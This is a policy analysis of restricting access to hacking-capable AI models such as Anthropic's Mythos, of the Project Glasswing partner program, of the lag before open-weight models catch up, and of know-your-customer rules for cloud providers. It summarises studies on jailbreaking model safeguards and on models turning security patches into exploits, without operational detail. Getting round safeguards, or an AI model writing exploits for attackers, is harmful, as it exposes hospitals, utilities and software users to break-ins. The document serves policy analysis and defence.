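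Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding was important.

Patching is slow largely because volunteers maintain much open-source software. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that fix their own code are faster. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Within three weeks of its launch, users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it, over three times the number on the open-source dashboard six months later. It ran on Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could use. The flaws may have been less serious on average,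 but the comparison suggests that patching speed depends at least as much on who owns the code as on which model finds the flaw.

### Shared repairs and private advantages

Some of the benefits reached people beyond the Glasswing partners. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The patch protects anyone who installs it, including firms in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The dashboard also lists flaws in OpenSSL, nginx and PostgreSQL, which a large share of the web relies on. In August Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

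When partners repaired their own products, the benefit went to their many customers, but not to everyone. Other gains stayed with the partners. One bank used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. All of the partners learned how to use such a model on a large body of code before their competitors could try. They shared their methods with each other, and in May Anthropic began offering some of the same tools to other qualifying customers on request.

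The most valuable private gain may be the chance to develop products early. Many of Anthropic's security partners had already built products on Claude Opus, and in August the company announced that it was working with them to put Mythos 5 in the tools they sell. This spreads the defensive benefit to hospitals and utilities that could never have joined Glasswing. It also gives the chosen vendors something to sell that their competitors may lack.

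Anthropic also gained from Glasswing, which introduced the company's most expensive model to some of the world's largest technology buyers. Since August, the company has sold Mythos scans to business customers through Claude Security. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) noted that the June expansion came one day after Anthropic announced its plan to go public. Demand from large organizations would help any company about to go public, though the timing is not evidence of a motive.

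### Europe's wait

The US government had access to Mythos before the public got Fable 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos for testing, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer for access.

Reports from early June conflict about whether ENISA had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited the Financial Times as reporting that NATO and ENISA had received it. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* described ENISA's terms as apparently still under negotiation. The US export-control order of June 12 then took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that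 a week later, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos still had the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA was cut off. Most likely, ENISA had been promised access in June but had little or no time to use it.

European reaction was sharp, and Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call". ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French technology site BDM, reported that the negotiations took five months and that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra.

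Anthropic and the US government share responsibility for this delay. Anthropic left ENISA out of its launch announcement, and the government's order then halted progress toward giving the agency access. ENISA advises the governments of 27 countries on cyberattacks, but American companies had been using the model since before April 7 and had five months to find flaws in their products before the agency could test it.

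### Fifty partners or thousands of defenders?

Anthropic's case for starting with a small group depends on how soon other companies have similar models. In June it expected many of them to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, every month in which mainly defenders have the tool is valuable, and every additional user adds an account that an attacker might hijack. The prediction that other companies would soon have such models has held up well. OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Cyber in November, and it scored 61% on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, although each company's models were tested on different tasks.

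In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from late April 2026, OpenAI objected to limiting strong models to "a very small number of approved partners". It argued that criminals can already do real harm with weaker models and will not wait for defenders to catch up. OpenAI wanted to give verified defenders at every level access, with stricter vetting for more powerful models, as in its Trusted Access for Cyber program. It planned to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security contractors and government-supported programs, since few of them could run such a model themselves.

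OpenAI's plan was partly a pitch against Anthropic, and it overstates how much the two companies disagreed. OpenAI also intended to give priority to firms that protect thousands or millions of others, including the big cloud companies, which is close to Anthropic's criterion. OpenAI was taking a smaller risk, because GPT‑5.5 was much worse than Mythos Preview at writing attacks. Anthropic agreed in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the companies mainly disagreed about how quickly to give them access.

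The patch counts support each company on a different point. Open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports from Anthropic alone, so having thousands more people search the same code would mostly have added to the backlog. But businesses patched their own code quickly once they had a suitable tool. This is a reason to give many firms a product that scans and repairs only software they own. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 in August, four and a half months after it announced Glasswing, and could perhaps have done it sooner.

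A week after the launch, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, made a more basic criticism. It accepts that holding the model back was a sign of seriousness, but objects that the public had seen only the successes, so outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic later reported that outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which partly addresses the objection. But by November they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate findings, and Anthropic gives priority to the serious ones, so the false-alarm rate for the model's full output is still unknown.

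Schneier also worried about unusual software, such as the code in medical devices and industrial controls. Mythos probably performs worst there when it works alone, because it saw little such code in training. But an attacker who knows the field could guide it, and defenders with the same knowledge often work at universities or small specialist firms that had no access. The June expansion added some healthcare and power companies. Independent researchers could not apply for access to Mythos until October, six months after the first partners were announced.

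Schneier's last objection is that a private company decided whose systems to defend first, and people who depend on other systems had no say. That objection would apply even if Anthropic had chosen perfectly. Axios made a related point when it called the labs "kingmakers". Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also need an AI company's permission to use the best models. Nationality makes the problem worse, because an American company will naturally think first of the software that Americans use, whereas a European might start with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

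In Anthropic's defense, it had to make a choice. Releasing the model to everyone would have exposed the public to attacks, and giving it to nobody would have left thousands of flaws in place. Waiting for governments to agree on a list might have used up the whole head start. This is a good defense of the April decision but a weaker one for the months that followed, when Anthropic could have published its criteria and opened applications instead of leaving organizations to lobby.

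Schneier called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. In April, Anthropic suggested that in the medium term this work might belong with an independent body of companies and public agencies. OpenAI's plan would give far more defenders access, but OpenAI would still decide who counts as a defender.

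## How much misuse do access restrictions prevent?

The benefit of an access restriction depends on how much the model would help attackers, how many of them the restriction stops and how long they have to wait for an equal model. A rough formula combines these factors:

*Harm prevented = extra harm per month if everyone had the model × share of attackers stopped × months until an equal model is freely available − harm to defenders who were also kept out.*

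The formula leaves out one benefit. If defenders fix flaws during those months, attackers find less to exploit afterwards.

Nobody has measured all of these quantities for any model. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Most of it concerns Claude Mythos Preview, because several outside groups tested that model and an open-weight model has since nearly matched it.

### What the model adds to an attack

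To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

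For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal, partly because early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks.

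Epoch found no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the serious ones that 21 organizations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The data-transfer library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

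The security startup AISLE went further and claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this doesn't show that a small model could replace Mythos. AISLE later said that its own AI system beat Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISLE has a commercial interest in that claim, but the curl result is consistent with it. Withholding Mythos Preview probably limited attackers' ability to write exploits more than their ability to find flaws.

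The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whole attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main test is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second test that simulated an industrial system, though Epoch notes that the version given to Glasswing partners later passed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

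Neither network had people defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it network access. Many potential victims fit that description, including many of the hospitals and water utilities that could not join Glasswing.

A large improvement in exploit writing doesn't necessarily cause an equally large increase in crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, which depends on people who sell stolen access or move money as well as on exploits. Saxe thinks criminals would gain more from a weaker model that they can run privately and use at every stage of an attack. If so, a seven-month jump in exploit writing adds less harm than the benchmarks suggest. It would add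 the most harm when used by groups that already have everything else they need, such as intelligence services and the best-organized gangs, which are also the hardest to keep out.

### How many attackers stay out

The evidence is weakest on how much misuse access restrictions prevent. A company can count the accounts it bans, but not the attackers it fails to notice or those who never applied because they would have had to show a passport.

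Requiring a login and monitoring use don't keep out every determined attacker. Saxe points to two threat reports in which Anthropic described intruders, including spies, who directed AI agents through successive stages of a break-in. The intruders used models that were open to the public, so the cases provide little evidence about trusted-partner programs.

Safeguards vary widely in how many attempts they stop. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested simple ways around its safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic. These methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, but never on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, however, and a serious attacker would also try more complex methods.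 A reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to the US export-control order in June.

An attacker could not sign up for Mythos Preview and would have had to steal or misuse a partner's account. That is much harder than getting around a refusal, although each of the roughly 200 member organizations had employees and systems that an attacker could target.

Distillation is a different kind of leak, which rival developers can carry out through accounts that hide their identity. According to a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, models produced by "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns" fall short of the originals but look comparable on some benchmarks and cost far less. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking skills of Z.ai's older GLM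 5.1 as an example.

Distillation shortens the time before criminals can download a model similar to the restricted one, but it doesn't give them accounts on the restricted model itself. In the formula, it therefore reduces the months of lag rather than the share of attackers stopped. A small partner program should slow distillation, since outsiders have few accounts from which to collect answers. But a rival can also train a similar model without those answers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

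### How long the lead lasts

To estimate the lag, researchers usually take the best open-weight model and look up when closed models first performed as well.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models in the summer of 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it has many more short tasks than simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

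Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open-weight models as lagging the frontier in general ability by an average of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at four months for the period since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for hacking, six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag in months |
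|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

AISI's two estimates suggest that the gap in hacking skills has narrowed. Epoch's latest figure doesn't clearly confirm this, because it comes from a different set of tests and falls at the top of AISI's newer range. Based on the whole table, a reasonable estimate of the gap is around half a year.

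AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon matched it. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and, imitating Glasswing on a small scale, gave selected security partners access two weeks before releasing the weights. The release came a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

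How similar GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Anthropic found that it came close at writing exploits (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Z.ai reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym benchmark, but Epoch AI had already judged that benchmark too easy to separate the best models. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). So attackers could download something close to Mythos Preview after about five months, but would probably have to wait somewhat longer for a model that fully matches it.

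Some new open models still lag behind closed ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, well below the newest closed models.

Open models also tend to be cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts with an open model, which partly makes up for its weaker skills.

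### What happened after the weights came out

The release of GLM-5.3 partly tests how much harm a model like Mythos causes when anyone can have it. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of such a disaster and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more break-ins, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

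A wave of disclosures, which some people called Black October, then revealed critical flaws in widely used software such as the coding platform GitLab. Incident responders were overstretched, the crypto exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert (2026) responded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely standing by the earlier argument but admitting to being nervous about it and conceding that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period.

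Black October is hard to interpret because a disclosed flaw is not an attack. Defenders find and report flaws too, and they report more of them when they have better tools. Lambert also doesn't trace the incidents to GLM-5.3, and crypto companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

Lambert's conclusion about April has another weakness. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services had spent about five months using Mythos Preview to repair their code. If the fall of 2026 was calmer than Wiblin feared, the restriction may be one reason, since an open release in April would have come before those repairs. The fears may instead have been exaggerated, and one release isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

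### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla used the time about as well as anyone, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. That was about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both the better models and its own improved methods for directing them and filtering their output. It is even more optimistic in *The zero-days are numbered*, where it writes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

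But an experiment that fall showed that Firefox was still vulnerable. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 used upcoming fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, an attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. Each attack took less than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, although the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000. The researchers spent about as much on Google Chrome without success.

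Each fix that defenders release during the head start exposes a flaw to anyone with a capable model until users install the update. Closed models also wrote exploits from patches earlier than open models did, and for a wider range of software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Restricting access kept that ability from most attackers for some months. To benefit fully from the head start, software makers also have to deliver updates faster, and Firefox and Chrome now ship them weekly.

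Mozilla has a paid security team and controls its own updates, but many other defenders have neither. By November, volunteer maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Hospitals are even slower. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, can't change its tactics in a week.

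### A worked example

The formula shows how these factors interact, though the figures below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose unrestricted access to a new model would let attackers cause an extra $100 million of harm each month, and restricting access would prevent 60% of it. The restriction would then prevent $60 million of harm a month.

The restriction also leaves some defenders without the model. Suppose criminals already know about flaws in these defenders' software that the defenders would have found with the model. The criminals use the flaws to cause $300 million of harm over the first three months. By then the victims have noticed the attacks and fixed the flaws, so the total stays at $300 million even if the restriction continues.

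After three months, the restriction has prevented $180 million of harm and caused $300 million, for a net loss of $120 million. After five months, the two amounts are equal. After nine months, it has prevented $540 million, for a net gain of $240 million.

The table also includes two variations. In one, the restriction leaks and stops only 40% of the harm. In the other, it stops 60%, and the repairs that defenders with access make during each month of lag prevent another $20 million of harm later.

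| Months of lag | Stops 60% | Stops 40% | Stops 60%, plus repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$120 million | −$180 million | −$60 million |
| 4 | −$60 million | −$140 million | +$20 million |
| 5 | $0 | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| 6 | +$60 million | −$60 million | +$180 million |
| 7 | +$120 million | −$20 million | +$260 million |
| 8 | +$180 million | +$20 million | +$340 million |
| 9 | +$240 million | +$60 million | +$420 million |

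If the restriction leaks, it needs seven and a half months to break even, longer than the latest estimates of the lag in hacking skills. With repairs, it needs less than four months. The 60% column shows both gains and losses within AISI's range of four to seven months, so even a precise estimate of the lag would not settle whether a restriction is worthwhile.

The result also depends on whether excluded defenders lose a fixed total or a set amount each month. If they lose $50 million a month, a restriction that prevents $60 million a month in misuse losses has a net benefit of $10 million a month, however long the lag. If they lose $70 million a month, the same restriction does $10 million more harm than good each month, so a longer lag increases the total loss.

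Admitting more defenders can help more than keeping out a few more attackers. Suppose the company admits enough defenders to halve the fixed $300 million loss, but the larger program leaks more, so it stops 50% of the harm instead of 60%. The program would then break even after three months rather than five. This supports Anthropic's decision to expand Glasswing in June, provided the new members could use the model and did not leak much.

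### Does restriction take money from resilience?

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues against relying on restriction. It argues that restriction can work only in the short term, because open models were just six to nine months behind by Lambert's estimate. It also argues that governments and companies devote money and attention to keeping people out that could go toward better patching and stronger infrastructure. Its main example is the Trump administration, which wanted to screen new models but also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps defend American infrastructure from cyberattacks.

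Stimson was right about the short term, since GLM-5.3 arrived even sooner than its estimate implied. Stimson's claim about money is weaker, because it gives no evidence that the cuts to CISA paid for access restrictions or resulted from them. Glasswing, the restriction Stimson criticizes most, came with free credits for finding flaws, and Epoch AI suspects that this spending explains part of the increase in disclosures. That restriction seems to have attracted money for defense.

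Stimson is more convincing about the government's priorities. It says the June 2 executive order set up a specific process for screening models for up to 30 days before release, but was vague about improving security. The delay does little good unless someone uses it to fix security weaknesses.

One reply to Stimson is that defenders patch their software during those few months, and Mozilla's work in April shows how much a prepared organization can do in one of them. But a volunteer who receives more reports than they can handle gains little from a head start. Paying that volunteer would make the same restriction more valuable, because it would increase the number of repairs in the example above. Restriction and resilience therefore work better together than Stimson suggests. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and mainly fears that it will become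 permanent.

Open models also help some defenders. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after a breach in 2026. In an emergency, a defender can run a downloaded model immediately instead of waiting two weeks for a company to approve an application.

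### Why biology may be different

A few months' head start does much less for defense in biology than in software, unless someone uses it to stockpile treatments or improve the detection of outbreaks. A software company can repair millions of computers with one update, but a new vaccine has to pass trials, and then people have to manufacture it and give it to patients one at a time.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But even with a perfect answer from a model, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so models could add less to an attacker's ability than the test scores suggest. AISI warns against applying its lag estimates for hacking to other fields.

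Software attacks happen every day, so researchers can at least look for a change in their number. The effect of restricting a biology model is harder to measure if the attacks it could enable are rare but very destructive. Suppose unrestricted access to such a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each month of an attack that causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a month, the same as in the software example. A restriction that prevents 60% of that harm for six months prevents $360 million on average. But it would prevent an attack in only about one in 2,800 such cases, and in nearly all the others no attack would have happened anyway. A company could therefore go years without an attack and still have almost no evidence of whether its restriction worked.

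The case for restricting dangerous biology skills is stronger than the case for restricting hacking skills, because early access to a model helps defenders fix less in biology and one mistake can do far more harm. Biology restrictions are also more fragile, since a single attacker with an open model may be enough to cause that harm. CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

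## What would identity checks at cloud companies add?

A model provider can only check the people who sign up for its service. Someone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.3 doesn't have to sign up, and neither does a group that trains its own model. But both need powerful chips, and many rent them by the hour from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The cloud company may then be the only business that could ask who they are and cut them off.

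For a long time, US rules made little use of this checkpoint. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department still did not regard cloud services as exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, says this gap helped data centers in places such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East build a business renting chips to customers who could not import them.

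### Checking only the largest customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, and often who owns the customer. Banks have to make these checks to detect money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that supply the computing power for frontier models to make the same kind of checks.

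Egan and Heim argued that a company keeps more control over chips it rents out than chips it sells. A seller can't take a chip back, and the buyer can combine it with others into a larger system. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access and knows how much computing power each customer uses. For this reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They also expected a ban to make American firms lose business and push China to build its own supply. They wanted to require a license only for large amounts of computing power, and only for organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

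The scheme applies above a threshold, which Egan and Heim define as the total number of calculations a customer buys. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total without looking at the customer's data. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip-hour is then 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a customer running 10,000 chips at full speed would reach the threshold after about 116 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%, which this customer would reach on days 58 and 93. If the customer hadn't passed the check by the time it reached the threshold, the provider would cut off access. The provider would usually know about such a customer much earlier, because customers negotiate orders of this size with its sales staff.

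Egan and Heim suggested that identity checks start at the computing power used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. They also wanted the threshold reviewed regularly, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and better defenses can make the same model less dangerous. By their figures, the computing power used for training was doubling every 6 to 12 months. At that pace, a leading model would need 8 to 64 times as much after three years, so a threshold fixed at the 2023 level would soon cover many companies well behind the frontier.

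A customer above the threshold would have to provide its registration documents, name its directors, and identify its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25% of it). The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing is for, watch for changes in use, and record which customers it accepted and refused. It would also report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than today's best models need.

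A new unit in the Commerce Department would write the rules with industry, run spot checks and fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties. It could also order a provider to stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim thought rewards for whistleblowers might also help, since providers understand their own systems much better than a new regulator would.

The scheme protects privacy by relying on billing data, but this limits what the provider can find out. Training a model and running one can both use thousands of chips, so a customer could lie about which it is doing. Some cloud services encrypt the work so the provider cannot see it. Egan and Heim hoped that the way a customer connects its chips, or perhaps patterns in network traffic, would help distinguish training from running.

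A customer could also split a project among several providers. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the computing in the example above, none would see more than 20% of the threshold, and none would issue even the first warning. Splitting a training run makes it slower and harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but developers may get better at it. Providers could detect split projects by comparing customer records, but this could break antitrust law unless the government says what is allowed. Egan and Heim point to methods that let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

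The scheme covers only the training of frontier models, not the computing needed to run them. That was reasonable in 2023, but it misses the kind of misuse for which there is now the best evidence. In the hacking tests described above, open-weight models needed about $1 to $1,000 of computing per attack. A criminal spending that little would fall far below the threshold, which only a $50 million project reaches. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this criminal would mean checking nearly everyone who rents a server.

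### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have applied to every American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, including companies that only resell another company's service. It would have covered free trials but not American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

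The rule combined orders from two presidents. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, dealt with hackers who rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added concerns about AI and foreign resellers, through whom a hacker could rent American servers without giving a name.

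Under the draft, each provider would write its own customer identification program and collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they log in from. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the provider would have no further duties. Otherwise, the provider would have to verify their identities and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

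The draft rule uses the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim's proposal, but the test matters more here because the rule depends on nationality. A foreign gang could register a company in Delaware, and the provider would take it for an American customer unless it looked up the owners. Owners could still hide by splitting the company among themselves. If five partners held 20% each, the provider would have to find out which of them exercised "substantial control". Some companies that commented on an earlier version in 2021 doubted that the checks would work at all, because skilled hackers know how to get past them.

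Foreign resellers would have to run their own identity-check programs. If a reseller didn't, or made no honest effort to prevent attacks, its American supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the problem. This would extend American rules, at the suppliers' expense, to companies that American regulators can't inspect.

The AI part was narrower. A provider would have to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks, and the report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The duty would apply if the provider had reason to know of such a deal, so it could not avoid reporting by ignoring evidence. The bureau planned to define these models separately and update the definition as the technology changed. Providers would not have to report an American customer's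 training run or a foreign customer's use of a finished open-weight model.

The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce bar customers from American clouds or set conditions for them. These "special measures" could apply to one foreign person with a record of misuse, or to everyone in a country where a significant number of people use American servers to attack others. The Secretary would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A measure against a whole country could still shut out thousands of firms that had passed every identity check.

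Providers with a strong program to detect and prevent abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The exemption would probably suit large providers best, since they have the staff to build such a program and document it for the government each year.

This draft would do more than Egan and Heim's scheme about someone running GLM-5.3 on rented servers, because it applies however little computing a customer rents. It would rarely stop a first attack, since the provider would know the customer's name but not what the servers were doing. It would help police after an attack and make it harder for a known attacker to rent servers again. An attacker could still avoid the checks by using an American accomplice, a stolen identity, a foreign cloud or a computer at home.

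Trump repealed Order 14110 on returning to office in January 2025, which removed the mandate for the training reports and the reseller checks. The repeal left his own Order 13984 in place, so the Commerce Department could still require identity checks and use special measures. But almost three years after the proposal, the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, also acted as if no such duty existed when they introduced a bill in June 2026. It would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to, as *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reported.

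### Congress, and a rule that did not wait for it

The Remote Access Security Act would instead let the Bureau of Industry and Security control remote use of American technology the way it controls shipments. According to Freshfields, "remote access" under the bill occurs when a foreign person connects over a network to use an item that is under US jurisdiction and located elsewhere. The person must also know this is happening, or be negligent in not knowing.

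The definition covers far more than AI chips, and the bill lets the bureau decide which items, countries and uses to control. The bureau could act only if the use might pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. So the bill itself would not require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. But a ban on serving certain customers is hard to obey without knowing who the customers are, so providers would probably introduce checks to avoid penalties.

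The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version a month earlier, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate after September 2024.

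If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, partly because Congress could attach it to the annual defense bill. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

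In November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the bureau issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates the chips in a data center instead of the act of logging in. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a license if the data center uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

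A data center operator therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, which is much of what a KYC check does. The bill would still matter because it would give the bureau clear authority over remote access itself.

| Measure | Which customers it concerns | What it would require | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Anyone buying enough computing to train a frontier model | Identity and ownership checks, reports on high-risk customers | Proposal from 2023 |
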